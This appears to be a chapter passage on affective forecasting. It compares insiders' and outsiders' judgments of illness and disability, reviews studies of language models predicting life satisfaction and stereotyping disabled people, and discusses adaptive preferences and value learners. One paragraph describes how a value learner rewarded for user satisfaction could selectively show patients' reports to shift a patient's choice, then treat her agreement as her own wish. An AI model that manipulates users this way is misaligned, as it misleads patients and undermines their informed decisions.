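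Life satisfaction varies widely among people with similar relative incomes. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) analysed answers from 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. Among people at the same step of their country's income ladder, the standard deviation averaged 2.17 on a ten-point scale. Two such people's answers would typically differ by about three points, so asking a single poor person is a bad way to predict how satisfied one would be with life on a low income. Someone from the same country should be a somewhat better guide, because part of the spread is between countries.

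These formulas leave out what a person knows about herself. Someone who has always been more cheerful than the people around her could start from the insiders' average and adjust it slightly upwards. This should predict her feelings better than either the average or her imagination alone.

### Forecasts of kidney disease with and without patients' ratings

For *What Would It Be Like for Me and for You?*, Walsh and Ayton (2009) questioned 80 people with chronic conditions and 80 without. The two groups did not differ reliably in happiness, according to Walsh's thesis, which includes the study. But people without the conditions predicted that people with them would be far less happy.

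People who had a condition also overestimated, though less than outsiders did, how much it affected others who had it and how much other conditions would affect someone. They considered themselves happier than others with the same condition, which can't have been true of most of them if they were typical of that group. A newly diagnosed patient will therefore get better information by asking other patients how they themselves are than by asking what the disease is like for most people.

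Even good information improves predictions only if people use it. In *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, Walsh and Ayton ran five studies in which participants, nearly all of them students, imagined a diagnosis and predicted their happiness a year later, from 1 (not happy) to 9 (very happy). In the first study, of 591 people, one group read a description of kidney failure and dialysis. A second group read only that ten people who had lived with an unnamed condition for at least a year had an average happiness of 6.5, and a third group read both. The 6.5 came from ten real people with kidney disease. It may have seemed surprisingly high to the participants, whose own current happiness averaged only 6.8.

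| Information | Predicted happiness | Distance from 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' average only | 5.69 | 0.81 |
| Patients' average and description | 4.36 | 2.14 |
| Description only | 3.83 | 2.67 |

Forecasts based only on the patients' average had about 70% less error than forecasts based only on the description, while forecasts based on both had only 20% less. The 20% figure is more realistic because a real patient nearly always knows what disease she has.

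Walsh and Ayton tested whether participants had good reasons to discount patients' reports. Participants might have had their own ideas about kidney disease, so in another study the researchers invented "piciloma", a viral illness with occasional headaches and shivers. When the average that patients had supposedly reported was raised from 3 to 7, people's forecasts rose by 1.90 points if they knew nothing else about the illness, but by only 0.83 if they had read a description. Participants might also have distrusted an average from only ten people, but changing the number to 1,000 made no difference.

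People also adjusted low averages upwards and high averages downwards. They did the same on a scale from 1 to 21, so a lack of room near the ends of the scale doesn't explain this. Some may have thought an extreme result wouldn't apply to them, and others may not have believed it.

None of the participants got kidney disease during the study, so 6.5 is only an estimate of how they would have felt. It is also an average from ten people, so if patients' happiness varied about as much as the forecasts did, the true average could easily be a point higher or lower. But even if it were 5.5, the forecast of 3.83 would be much too pessimistic.

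False reports can also influence people. Walsh and Ayton falsely told a different sample that patients with kidney disease averaged 2.5. Those who also read the description predicted 3.36 for themselves, lower than the 3.83 that people in the first study predicted from the description alone. An adviser who is dishonest or has bad data could therefore make forecasts worse by citing insiders' supposed reports.

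Knowing how widely insiders differ may also help. Walsh gave people a short tutorial that encouraged them to think about the range of well-being among people with a condition. Their forecasts became less extreme, although the tutorial contained no new information about the condition. She suggests that outsiders picture an extreme case and treat it as typical.

### Language models that predict life satisfaction

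A large language model is an AI system that learns to produce text by training on a huge amount of it. It has never been ill or poor, so it is an outsider to every condition, but its training data include far more insiders' accounts than any doctor could read.

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested four models in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. They used data on 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey. The models received details such as each person's age, income, health, employment and country, and predicted that person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10.

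For comparison, the researchers fitted a regression, a formula that adds up weighted characteristics, to 80% of the sample and tested it on the rest. Its predictions differed from people's actual answers by an average of 1.37 points, compared with 1.57 for GPT and LLaMA and 1.80 for Gemma, the least accurate of the four.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues compare an extra error of 0.4 points to the effect of unemployment or marriage. This comparison makes the error sound worse than it is, because losing a job lowers satisfaction across a whole group, whereas the models' extra errors can be in either direction. The regression also had a large advantage, because the researchers had fitted it to about 51,000 people's answers to the question it had to predict, and the models had no such examples. This was a little like the speed dates, in that the regression used other people's ratings and the models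 used a profile.

The researchers also compared how much each characteristic mattered in people's answers and in the models' predictions, with the other characteristics held constant. The models exaggerated the harm of poor health and unemployment and understated the effects of income and of how free people felt. All except Claude gave too much weight to education.

The models exaggerate the harm of illness and unemployment, which resembles outsiders' impact bias. Their result for income does not resemble it, since the Americans surveyed by Kahneman and by Aknin and their colleagues overestimated how unhappy people with low incomes are. The models therefore don't simply repeat human forecasting errors. But the two income results aren't directly comparable, because the regression held health and freedom constant and the Americans' forecasts did not.

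The models greatly underestimated the differences between countries. After adjustment for people's characteristics, actual satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of that level. They were too high for Ethiopia and Zimbabwe and too low for Mexico and Colombia. Errors tended to be larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet access, which fits the researchers' explanation that the training data contain little text from those places.

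### Supplying a corrective fact

Claude predicted that people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe were about as satisfied with their lives as Americans with similar characteristics, or more satisfied. Pataranutaporn and colleagues then gave it one general fact, that average life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa than in most other regions. With this information, Claude made predictions for 14,000 people in 14 countries.

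The language model correctly predicted lower values for the four African countries than for the United States, but its predictions for those countries were still too high. Giving it a true average corrected only part of the error, as it did when Walsh and Ayton told students how happy patients were on average.

The fact also changed predictions for ten countries it didn't mention, five in Latin America and five elsewhere, including Germany and Japan. There were early signs that it also changed how much weight Claude's predictions gave to characteristics such as health and income. Some change for Latin America may be reasonable, because a fact about Africa's position relative to other regions also gives information about those regions. It is harder to see why the fact should change how much a person's health matters in the predictions.

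The same thing could happen with facts about illness. If a developer tells a model that dialysis patients' moods are close to normal, its predictions about dialysis may improve. But it may also start to predict better moods for people with chronic pain or depression, conditions for which there is less evidence that people adapt. The developer would need to test the model on conditions the correction didn't cover.

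The researchers also tested how models generalize from new information by giving them invented studies about absurd characteristics. One set linked hearing unicorn voices to higher life satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion to lower satisfaction, or the reverse. They then asked the models about people with in-between characteristics, such as befriending creatures that speak in riddles. Predictions from GPT, Gemma and LLaMA shifted according to how similar the wording was to each original phrase, while Claude's changed much less.

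Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that the models rely on similar wording rather than understanding. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because it had no correct answers for the in-between cases. A person who believed the invented studies might also guess that similar companions have similar effects.

### Results from newer models

Powdthavee's 2026 study tested six newer models on the World Values Survey. The table shows how much satisfaction varied among people at the same income step, and how much average satisfaction rose with each step.

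| | Standard deviation | Rise per income step |
|---|---|---|
| People's own answers | 2.17 | 0.217 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 0.256 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.90 | 0.262 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.64 | 0.240 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 0.249 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.02 | 0.239 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.95 | 0.284 |

All six models slightly exaggerated the difference in satisfaction between income groups. This doesn't show that newer models have reversed the earlier error, because the 2025 study held health, employment and other characteristics constant, and these figures apparently aren't adjusted for them.

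The models' predictions varied 24% to 60% less than people's answers. Good forecasts can also vary less than the answers, because a profile leaves out much of what makes one person more satisfied than another. The best guess for each person is therefore close to the average for people with similar profiles. If the details in a profile explained 30% of the variance in satisfaction, the standard deviation of the best possible predictions would be about 55% (√0.30) of the standard deviation of people's answers. Gemini's wider spread could therefore reflect extra random error rather than more accurate predictions for individuals.

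Because of this narrow spread, a government that used such predictions in place of a survey would find too few very dissatisfied people, and they may be the ones who most need help. The 2025 models also made their largest errors for people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or below, though the regression had the same weakness to a lesser degree.

The newer models did reproduce the less obvious pattern that satisfaction varies more among people with low incomes. To test where this came from, Powdthavee removed income from 2,000 profiles and had Claude Sonnet 5 predict satisfaction again. The pattern hardly changed, so the model could evidently produce it from other details in the profiles. Leaving a sensitive fact out of a profile may therefore do little to stop a model's predictions from reflecting it.

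### How models portray disabled people

Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B write social media posts in the role of a disabled person. Some prompts left the disability unspecified, and others named autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or depression. Each model wrote 360 of these posts and another 360 in the role of "a person". The researchers compared them with Reddit posts in which disabled people introduced themselves, using software to label emotions and signs of depression. They found that the models often idealized disabled people's lives and removed or played down the difficulties that real people described.

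Bombieri and Rospocher (2025), in *Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling*, instead had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and OLMo 2 32B each answer questionnaires 200 times as a resident of the United States. They then repeated this with a detail added about the person, such as sex, ethnicity or having a disability. Disability changed the answers most. The 2026 paper describes the resulting profiles as stereotyped, with less education, lower incomes and lower life satisfaction.

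Both results can be true because the comparisons differ. The models gave their default American an implausibly high average life satisfaction, between 7.4 and 8.06 depending on the model, compared with 5.96 in a real survey. None of the default profiles had a low score. A disabled character could therefore score well below the default and still be more satisfied than real disabled people. In the social media study, the models similarly associated careers and entertainment disproportionately with people who had no disability.

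Neither study establishes how accurately models predict disabled people's feelings. People may post on Reddit because they are struggling or want advice, so their posts may be gloomier than their usual mood. The lower incomes in the profiles also partly reflect disabled people's actual circumstances, as Bombieri and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers can measure the stereotype only by comparing the profiles with disabled Americans' actual incomes, education and satisfaction.

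A stereotype can also affect practical advice. In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) tested whether language models gave worse answers when a question mentioned a disability. They gave 21 models pairs of questions, such as how parents can support their children's education at home and how they can do so for children with impaired vision. Another model scored the answers for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. Depending on the model, the answer about disability scored at least 5% lower in 23% to 57% of pairs. LLaMA 3.1 8B, for example, recommended Braille for people with impaired hearing.

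These percentages are hard to interpret because the researchers counted answers that got worse without reporting how many got better. If scores fluctuated at random, nearly half the pairs could show a decline. Average scores don't have this problem, and for LLaMA 3.1 8B they were reliably lower when a question mentioned impaired vision. But questions about a particular disability require more specialised knowledge, so difficulty may explain part of the decline. All the models in these three disability studies are old, and newer ones may do better.

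### What a value learner would inherit

A value learner is an AI system that uses people's words, ratings or choices to infer what they value, so that it can advise them or act for them. For example, a hospital might use one to help patients decide whether to have a colostomy. Its advice would depend heavily on whose words, ratings or choices it learned from.

A value learner trained on text by outsiders would learn outsiders' expectations. Someone writing about a character's paralysis will probably give more space to the wheelchair than to an ordinary afternoon, so a system trained on many such stories could overestimate how much of life paralysis affects. Other stories could lead it to underestimate disabled people's difficulties. Bombieri and colleagues, for example, describe a genre that presents disabled people mainly as inspiring examples of courage. Because the errors run in both directions,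 a developer can't correct them by making every prediction more positive.

Ratings by healthy people could make a model's predictions about illness worse. Developers often train models to produce answers that people rate highly. A healthy rater may find it implausible, or even callous, for a model to tell a patient that people on dialysis are in a good mood most of the time. Walsh and Ayton's participants discounted a report of this kind even though it was true. If raters do the same, training would push the model towards what healthy people already believe, even if its original answer was accurate.

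Insiders' own reports are the best evidence of experienced utility, especially reports of how they feel at the moment. A system that learned from them would avoid the outsider's pessimism about dialysis. It would also reproduce any change in how insiders use the rating scale, and it would learn little about people who had died or were too ill to answer. It should give less weight to insiders' statements about other patients, which Walsh and Ayton found less accurate than their reports about themselves.

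Choices reveal decision utility, and people make them on the basis of forecasts. If they choose only according to how they expect to feel, a system that infers value from their choices will arrive at:

inferred value = experienced utility + forecasting error

Collecting more choices doesn't remove the second term. If a thousand people refuse colostomies because they expect to be miserable, the system will predict with high confidence that colostomies make people miserable. It may then advise the next patient to refuse one. If she does, she will never report what living with one is like, and there will be less evidence to correct the error.

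Insiders' choices are also biased. Walsh and Ayton asked people with chronic conditions whether they would rather have a different one, and found an endowment effect, a tendency to prefer what one already has. A value learner might therefore reach opposite conclusions about which of two conditions is better, depending on whether it learned from the choices of people with the first or the second.

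Combining these sources is not enough either, because their biases may not cancel out. A value learner also has to assume something about how each source goes wrong, and that assumption may affect its advice more than the amount of data does.

People's preferences also change. A patient may dread a colostomy today but, a year after the operation, be willing to give up very little to be rid of it. Advice based on her present wishes would then conflict with advice based on her later ones, even if the system had recorded both perfectly. Her later wishes also depend partly on the advice, because she will develop them only if she has the operation.

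A value learner can also influence preferences directly. By choosing which other patients' reports to show the patient, it could make the operation sound better or worse, then count her agreement as evidence of what she had wanted all along. In the piciloma study, an invented average shifted forecasts by almost two points, which suggests that this might be easy. A system that developers reward for users' satisfaction would have an incentive to do it. Showing no reports would also affect her decision, because she would rely on her imagination, which is often wrong. Showing her a representative set of real reports, including the bad ones, would at least influence her with accurate information.

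Researchers who build a system to predict what an unconscious patient would want have to decide what counts as a correct prediction. They could score the system by how well it matches the advance directive the patient wrote while healthy. But her directive is partly an affective forecast, so a system that matched it perfectly would reproduce her forecasting errors. They could instead use reports from people who survived in a similar condition, which would show how those people felt about their lives but not whether this patient would have agreed with them.

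## Whether outsiders' errors give insiders authority

A hospital treats insiders as the better judges of life with a severe illness when it relies on survivors' reports instead of what people wrote while they were healthy. The usual reason for trusting insiders more is that outsiders forecast badly. The fourth premise of the vindication argument generalizes this reasoning into the rule that if error explains only one group's judgment, the other group deserves more trust.

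Suppose a waiter tells a customer that the soup is good, and a friend says that it has no taste. The friend then turns out to have a heavy cold. The cold removes a reason to doubt the waiter, but it isn't evidence about the soup. If the waiter praises every dish, the customer still doesn't know whether the soup is good.

A little probability makes the difference exact. Each report about a condition multiplies the odds that life in it is good by some factor. The factor is the probability that people would give that report if the life were good, divided by the probability that they would give it if the life were bad. If the two groups' errors are independent:

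odds after both reports = starting odds × insiders' factor × outsiders' factor

Suppose the starting odds are even, insiders are three times as likely to say they are content if their lives are good, and outsiders are four times as likely to predict misery if those lives are bad:

1 × 3 × ¼ = ¾

The life is then slightly more likely to be bad than good. If psychologists discover that outsiders predict misery whether the life is good or bad, the outsiders' factor becomes 1, and the odds rise to 3 to 1 in favour of a good life. But if insiders also say they are content in either case, their factor is 1 too, and the odds are even again. Research on outsiders' mistakes can change only the outsiders' factor. Finding out whether the insiders' factor is large or close to 1 requires studying insiders.

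Outsiders' forecasts can also be informative. Healthy people exaggerated how much lung disease and diabetes reduce quality of life, but they were right that lung disease reduces it more. Researchers can correct for a consistent bias if they know its size. But they learn its size by comparing forecasts with insiders' reports, so they can't then use the corrected forecasts to check whether those reports were right.

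### What each error implies about insiders

The focusing illusion leads outsiders to give a loss too much weight, but an insider who rarely thinks about the loss can still be worse off because of it. A man who loses his sense of smell may stop thinking about it within a few months. He still can't smell coffee in the morning or the garden after rain, and moments that used to be pleasant are now neutral.

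That is a loss even if only feelings matter, but he may be unable to report it, because he can't notice a pleasure that doesn't occur. A record of his moods from before might reveal it. The dialysis study had no such record, and its comparison with healthy people was too small to rule out a modest difference.

People fail to notice gains in the same way. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, points out that people are not clearly much happier than they were a century ago, although they live longer and are richer, freer and better educated. Hardly anyone concludes from this that longer lives and better education are worth nothing.

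Immune neglect is a bigger problem for the vindication argument, because some of the coping that outsiders overlook could also make insiders' judgments less accurate. The job applicants whom a single student rejected had good reason to discount his decision, since he had asked them irrelevant questions. The Texans who came to think better of George W. Bush before he took office had less reason to change their minds. Both groups failed to foresee how they would reinterpret what happened, so the forecasting error alone can't show whether the reinterpretation was reasonable.

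The same goes for coping with illness. In *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues (2022) distinguish eight forms of adaptation, including becoming insensitive to something unpleasant, putting it in perspective, acquiring new preferences, coming to see a condition as part of oneself, and having other people keep problems away. They argue that any of these can be good or bad, depending on the details.

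In one study, older people with impaired vision relied more on their other senses, simplified daily tasks and used magnifiers. A woman who buys a magnifier so that she can read has solved part of her problem, while a woman who decides that reading never mattered much has adjusted her aims to fit the problem. An outsider who foresees neither response will be too pessimistic about both women, perhaps by the same amount.

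Insiders may also start to complain and then stop themselves. Klausen and colleagues quote a care home resident who said he was not dissatisfied with anything at all. He then mentioned being a little annoyed when people repeated something he had asked them to stop, but broke off with "well, forget it!" Klausen and colleagues suggest that he was following a norm against complaining about small things, or remembering how easy-going he is. In either case, his claim that nothing dissatisfied him left out something that bothers him.

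The impact bias can't by itself support insiders' authority, because it describes outsiders' overestimates of misery without explaining them. Psychologists also measure the bias by subtracting people's later reports from their forecasts, which assumes the accuracy of those reports. A large impact bias therefore isn't independent evidence that the reports are accurate.

### Sour grapes and small mercies

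In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they must be sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable against utilitarianism in "Sour grapes", an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). If the aim is to satisfy people's wants, keeping the fox away from the grapes does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, one that limited options have shaped in a way that may make it a poor guide to what is good for the person.

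An insider's contentment may show only that her wants have shrunk to fit her options. A man who can no longer walk may stop wanting to climb hills, and then stop wanting to go out at all, and he could be equally content at each stage.

Elster distrusts only some changes of mind. In his example, a farm labourer is reluctant to move to the city but prefers it once he lives there. If the labourer has learned something about cities, he should still prefer them after moving back to the country, but if he has only got used to city life, his preference should switch back. Elster warns that this test is imperfect because an addiction can also outlast the situation that produced it.

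The colostomy research comes close to Elster's test. Former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, which looks more like habituation than learning. Satisfaction rose only among patients with permanent ostomies, which also fits the fable of the sour grapes. Neither result is decisive, because the groups differed in other ways too.

Other results don't fit the fable of the sour grapes well. Elster observes that a person who wants many things she can't have is probably not adapting her wants to her options. Dialysis patients who would give up years of life for normal kidneys clearly still want them. The patients Riis and colleagues studied even overestimated how happy they would be without the disease. This resembles the opposite tendency, which Elster calls counteradaptive, to find things more attractive because they are out of reach.

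How a person revises her views also matters. A man in a less than perfect marriage can dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him, or learn to appreciate the woman who accepted him. Elster associates the first response with sour grapes and the second with deliberate "character planning", which he thinks can make people better off without making them less autonomous. The patients who rated their own disease more highly, while rating most other misfortunes as healthy people did, seem closer to the second, but we can't tell from their ratings whether they did this deliberately.

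A complete reversal of preferences is more suspicious. Elster imagines a free civilian who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once inside, he comes to want to be a guard even more than he wants to be free. Losing an option might reasonably make someone care less about how it compares with others, but it gives them no reason to reverse the whole ranking.

Elster also grants that a wish can produce a true belief. An employee's wish for a promotion may make her believe she is about to get one, and she may also have good evidence for it. So a suspicious origin is a reason to check a judgment, but it doesn't prove the judgment false. Likewise, if fear makes a healthy outsider think that life after a stroke would be terrible, his fear doesn't show that it would be fine. The fourth premise moves too quickly from the cause of a judgment to how far anyone should trust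 it.

Contentment can fall while things get better. Elster supposes that the Industrial Revolution made people less satisfied because it raised their wants faster than their ability to satisfy them. He thinks it could still have been an improvement if it freed them from wants that poverty had kept small, although he admits that he can't define an autonomous want. Similarly, a rehabilitation service that shows newly blind people what jobs they could do might make them more frustrated for a while, and anyone who judged the service only by their contentment would then close it.

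Elster's *Sour Grapes* (2016 edition) quotes La Fontaine's version of the fable, in which the poet ends by asking whether the fox didn't do better than to complain. Perhaps he did, because giving up on the grapes saves him a lot of misery if they really are out of reach. But his change of mind is still poor evidence of what the grapes are like.

Sen is concerned with people who are severely deprived. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes his remark that someone hungry, ill and without shelter can still be happy if he has learned to "take pleasure in small mercies". In their introduction to the 1982 volume, Sen and Williams add that people under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage or the experience to want freedom. Sen concludes that happiness is the wrong measure of how well people's lives are going. A more limited conclusion would still weaken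 the vindication argument. If people would say they were content whether their lives were good or they had stopped hoping for anything better, the insiders' factor is close to 1.

The German study of poverty can't show how often this happens among people who have always been poor. Health surveys in India seem to support Sen. According to *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* (2023), wealthier Indians tend to report more illness than poorer Indians, although life expectancy and mortality suggest that the poor are sicker. In *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, Onur and Velamuri (2018) compared people's answers with medical tests and found that self-reports substantially understated hypertension and lung disease.

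The survey results show that people can be badly wrong about their own condition, but not that they have learned to be content with it. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so a man who rarely sees a doctor may not know he has it and still be right about how he feels. The results would support Sen more directly if they showed that poor people had symptoms and thought them too ordinary to mention.

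### Disabled people's testimony

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argued in 2009 that critics often use the idea of adaptive preferences circularly. Martha Nussbaum treats an adaptive preference as a preference for something suboptimal. A critic who calls a deaf woman's contentment adaptive in this sense must already assume that deafness is bad for her, which she denies. Barnes concludes that the critic needs independent evidence that deafness is bad for her. Marsh and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) both discuss Barnes's work.

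This is a good objection to anyone who doubts the woman only because they think nobody could be happy like that. It works less well against Elster, who looks at how a want arose and doesn't have to assume that what the person stopped wanting was good. But his approach requires evidence about the particular person. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, argues that neither account supports the blanket claim that adaptation has distorted disabled people's judgments of their own lives.

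Barnes also thinks the adaptive-preference explanation proves too much, because a critic could equally tell a gay man that he only thinks he is happy being gay because he has adapted to it. Marsh replies that the critic can refuse to say this if she doesn't believe that being gay is bad for people. That reply is consistent, but it means the critic's conclusion depends on her prior opinion of each condition, and readers who don't share that opinion have no reason to accept the conclusion.

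History gives some reason to distrust such opinions. Barnes points out that in the 1950s most people thought it was common sense that being gay was worse than being straight. She describes the dismissal of disabled people's word as testimonial injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for giving someone too little credibility because of prejudice. In a reply to two critics, Barnes (2016) argued that they had overlooked what is epistemically distinctive about discussing a marginalized group.

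Marsh accepts that society's record of misjudging minorities should make people more open to what disabled people say, but he doubts that this record alone is enough reason to believe them. He imagines hermits who have neither the capacity nor the desire for relationships and who say that this is just another way of being different. Many people would still think the hermits were missing something. If the record is enough reason to believe disabled people, it is unclear why it would not also be enough reason to believe the hermits.

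*‘You Say You’re Happy, but…’* (Goering, 2008) recommends a presumption in favour of believing disabled people's claims. This fits the evidence from forecasting experiments fairly well. Outsiders know they tend to be too gloomy, so they should need more than their own gloomy view to reject what an insider tells them. But a presumption can be overturned, and it doesn't establish that the insider is right. Goering also limits her argument mainly to people who can express their views, which those with very profound impairments may be unable to do.

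Experience supports some of a person's claims better than others. Marsh gives the example of Anita, a deaf woman who says that she is happy and values being deaf. She knows much more about this than a stranger who imagines her life as a constant nightmare. But if she has never heard anything, her experience is a weaker basis for saying that she would have been no happier as a hearing person. Marsh compares this to his own confident belief that he would have been less happy as a lawyer in Australia, though he has never been there or practised law.

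The limit also applies to a hearing man who says he would have been less happy had he been born deaf. Outsiders who have learned to distrust their own forecasts about deafness shouldn't treat Anita's forecast about hearing as a report of experience.

Claims about disabled people as a group are even harder to judge, because insiders disagree. The writer Ellen Painter Dollar, who has a disorder that makes bones break easily, says she hates her disability but not her life. Marsh also cites a survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, in which 58% did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a 2023 review by Avram Hiller, who concluded that most disabled people lead good lives but that their average ratings are somewhat lower than other people's, and much lower for some disabilities. Outsiders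 who defer to insiders must therefore still decide which insiders to believe about the condition in general.

A minority can also lower the average substantially. If a disability had no effect on the satisfaction of nine people in ten but lowered the tenth person's by 4 points, the average loss would be 0.4 points, although most people with the disability could truthfully say that it had not made them less satisfied.

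Some testimony requires very little trust in people's reports of their feelings, because it describes facts that others could confirm. Connie Panzarino, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, was 42 and mostly paralysed when she described running a psychotherapy practice, owning her home, making art by mouth and taking a blender to restaurants so that she could eat lobster with her friends. Her account corrects an outsider who pictured her lying in bed with nothing to do, without relying on a rating scale.

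Adaptation shapes healthy people's judgments too. Few healthy people are upset that they will probably die before the age of 110, perhaps because living longer has never been an option. Marsh argues that anyone who explains away a disabled person's contentment as a product of human psychology should apply the same explanation to their own contentment. Healthy people also overlook many of the bad things in their lives, and Marsh estimates that about 80% of people have an optimism bias.

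This is a strong argument against doubting only disabled people, but a weaker one for believing them, because a consistent sceptic could doubt everyone. Marsh accepts this and argues that people who want to keep their confidence in their own lives should extend more of it to disabled people.

He also gives a moral reason. Disbelief can be painful and disrespectful, so a person who isn't sure should worry about being wrong. But an official who believes that disability does no harm may cut the support that makes contented lives possible. These reasons bear on how to treat people and what to say to them, but they don't make an insider's valuation more likely to be correct.

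### Experiences that change the judge

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014), which Marsh cites on becoming disabled, raises a different difficulty. Paul discusses experiences that teach a person something she couldn't have learned any other way and also change what she cares about most. Having a first child is one of her main examples. A woman can't tell what it will be like for her by imagining it, and she can't simply rely on her present preferences, because having the child may replace them.

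Insiders learn something from such an experience, which is a reason to listen to them, but they may also have acquired preferences that make them approve of the result. Paul illustrates the problem with an invitation to become a vampire. Friends who have already accepted all say that it is wonderful and that no human could understand. They know something that humans don't, but they also have vampires' tastes now, and they might be just as pleased if the change had been terrible for the people they used to be.

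One reply is that outsiders can rely on testimony instead of imagination. A person can know how people tend to feel after living with blindness without knowing what blindness is like, just as the women in the speed-dating experiment could predict their enjoyment from a stranger's rating. Evidence about many people can also fill gaps in one person's experience. Marsh notes that if people who become deaf generally do as well as hearing people, Anita has some support for saying that she wouldn't have been happier with hearing. That support would come from the statistics, though, rather than from her own life.

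Paul objects that a person who chooses her future from statistics alone loses something important by not choosing from her own point of view. That loss is real, but it seems worth accepting when her point of view is known to be inaccurate. A patient who wants to know whether she will be miserable on dialysis has good reason to rely on patients' records rather than her own imagination.

Testimony helps less when a person's preferences will change. Suppose a violinist is going deaf, and former musicians tell her that after a few years they stopped minding the loss of music. They may be right that she will stop minding too, but she may now see that change as part of the loss. More testimony can make the prediction more certain, but it doesn't settle whether she should judge her future by the values she has today or by the ones she will have then.

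### A woman who has lost her sight

Suppose an illustrator goes blind at 45, and her friends expect her to be miserable. Six years later, she says that she is happy, that her life is as good as before, and that she wouldn't accept a 5% risk of death to get her sight back. In a standard gamble, refusing that risk means she values her present condition above .95.

Research on forecasting makes her friends' expectation a poor reason to doubt that she is happy. It says much less about whether her life is as good as before, or about what risk is worth taking to see again. Other evidence could make these claims more or less credible:

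| Evidence | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| The moods she records at random moments match her description of her week | Raises trust that she is happy |
| She rated her life no higher before she lost her sight | Raises trust that her life is as good as it was |
| She still rates a bad marriage or a long commute as she used to | Makes scale recalibration less likely |
| She has found new work, kept her friends and learned to read braille | Raises trust that she has solved problems and not just lowered her aims |
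| She says she misses drawing | Raises trust that she hasn't talked herself out of everything she lost |
| She now says that illustration was never worth doing | Lowers trust in her comparison, since this looks like sour grapes |
| She wrongly believes that no employer would hire a blind person | Lowers trust in any valuation that depends on this belief |
| She tells her family she is happy but says otherwise in an anonymous survey | Lowers trust that she is happy |

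The rating from before she lost her sight is especially useful. She has lived both with and without sight, and Marsh thinks listeners should give much more weight to testimony from such a person than from someone who has known only one state. But people can misremember their former lives, as the kidney transplant patients seem to have done. A rating she gave at the time avoids that problem, provided illness had not already begun to lower it.

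The worst period may also be over. Marsh points out that becoming disabled can be bad for someone even if living with the disability is not. If the blind woman spent two years frightened, unemployed and learning to cross the road, her life today could be as good as it was at 44, but going blind could still have made her life as a whole worse.

Suppose a surgeon offers her a safe operation that would restore her sight. If she understands the offer, turns it down and remains content, her contentment doesn't depend on having no alternative. This is Elster's test of being free to do otherwise. If she accepts, that doesn't prove she was unhappy or lying, because a happy person can still want to see. If she becomes restless while waiting for the operation, hope might be the cause, as it may have been for the patients with reversible ostomies, so it would be unfair to treat her restlessness as proof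 that she had been unhappy all along.

A blind woman's refusal to take a 5% risk of death for a cure is weaker evidence about blindness than it looks. A sighted person with a bad back might refuse the same odds for a cure of their own. Asking the blind woman how many years of life she would give up to see, and whether she would accept a small risk for smaller benefits, would help separate her view of blindness from her fear of dying.

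She could be right about all of this and still be a poor guide to what others owe her. Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, argues that a preference can be an unreliable guide to what a person is entitled to without being irrational or a bad guide to her own interests. The illustrator may not care that the local buses have no spoken announcements, because she stopped taking the bus years ago and enjoys working at home. Her enjoyment is a good reason for her to stay at home, but it doesn't give the bus company a reason not to install announcements.

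## Whether predicted happiness settles what a condition is worth

Suppose a woman who loves hill-walking is about to lose the use of her legs. An adviser who can predict feelings without error tells her that she will be unhappy for two years and that her mood will then be as good as it is now. If she believes this, does she still have reason to mind losing the use of her legs?

If all that matters is how a life feels, she has reason to mind only the two bad years. Many people would say she is losing something more, even if she never feels its absence. Better forecasts can't settle this disagreement, because both sides accept the same forecast.

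### Adding up feelings

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, worked out how to measure an experience by its feelings alone. They revived the idea of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, for whom utility meant pleasure and pain. Their basic unit is instant utility, which is how good or bad a moment feels. Total utility is the sum over all the moments, each counting equally whenever it comes. For a period with a known average, that means:

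total utility = average feeling × time

Suppose the hill-walker has 20 years left, and that her mood would average 0.8 if she kept the use of her legs, on the −2 to 2 scale from the dialysis study. If she is paralysed, it averages −0.5 for two years and 0.8 for the other 18:

Not paralysed: 20 × 0.8 = 16.0

Paralysed: 2 × (−0.5) + 18 × 0.8 = 13.4

She loses 2.6, equal to three and a quarter years at her usual mood, so even someone who adapts completely can lose a good deal on this measure. If her mood settled at 0.7 instead of 0.8, she would lose 4.4, or five and a half years, because a small difference adds up over 18 years.

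Adding up feelings makes sense only if zero stands for a neutral feeling and a mood rated 2 is twice as good as a mood rated 1. Kahneman and his co-authors think people can recognise a neutral feeling, much as they can tell when water is neither hot nor cold. The second condition is harder to meet. In a later lecture, *QALYs Versus Experience*, Kahneman (2008) called the conditions for adding up feelings "very stringent".

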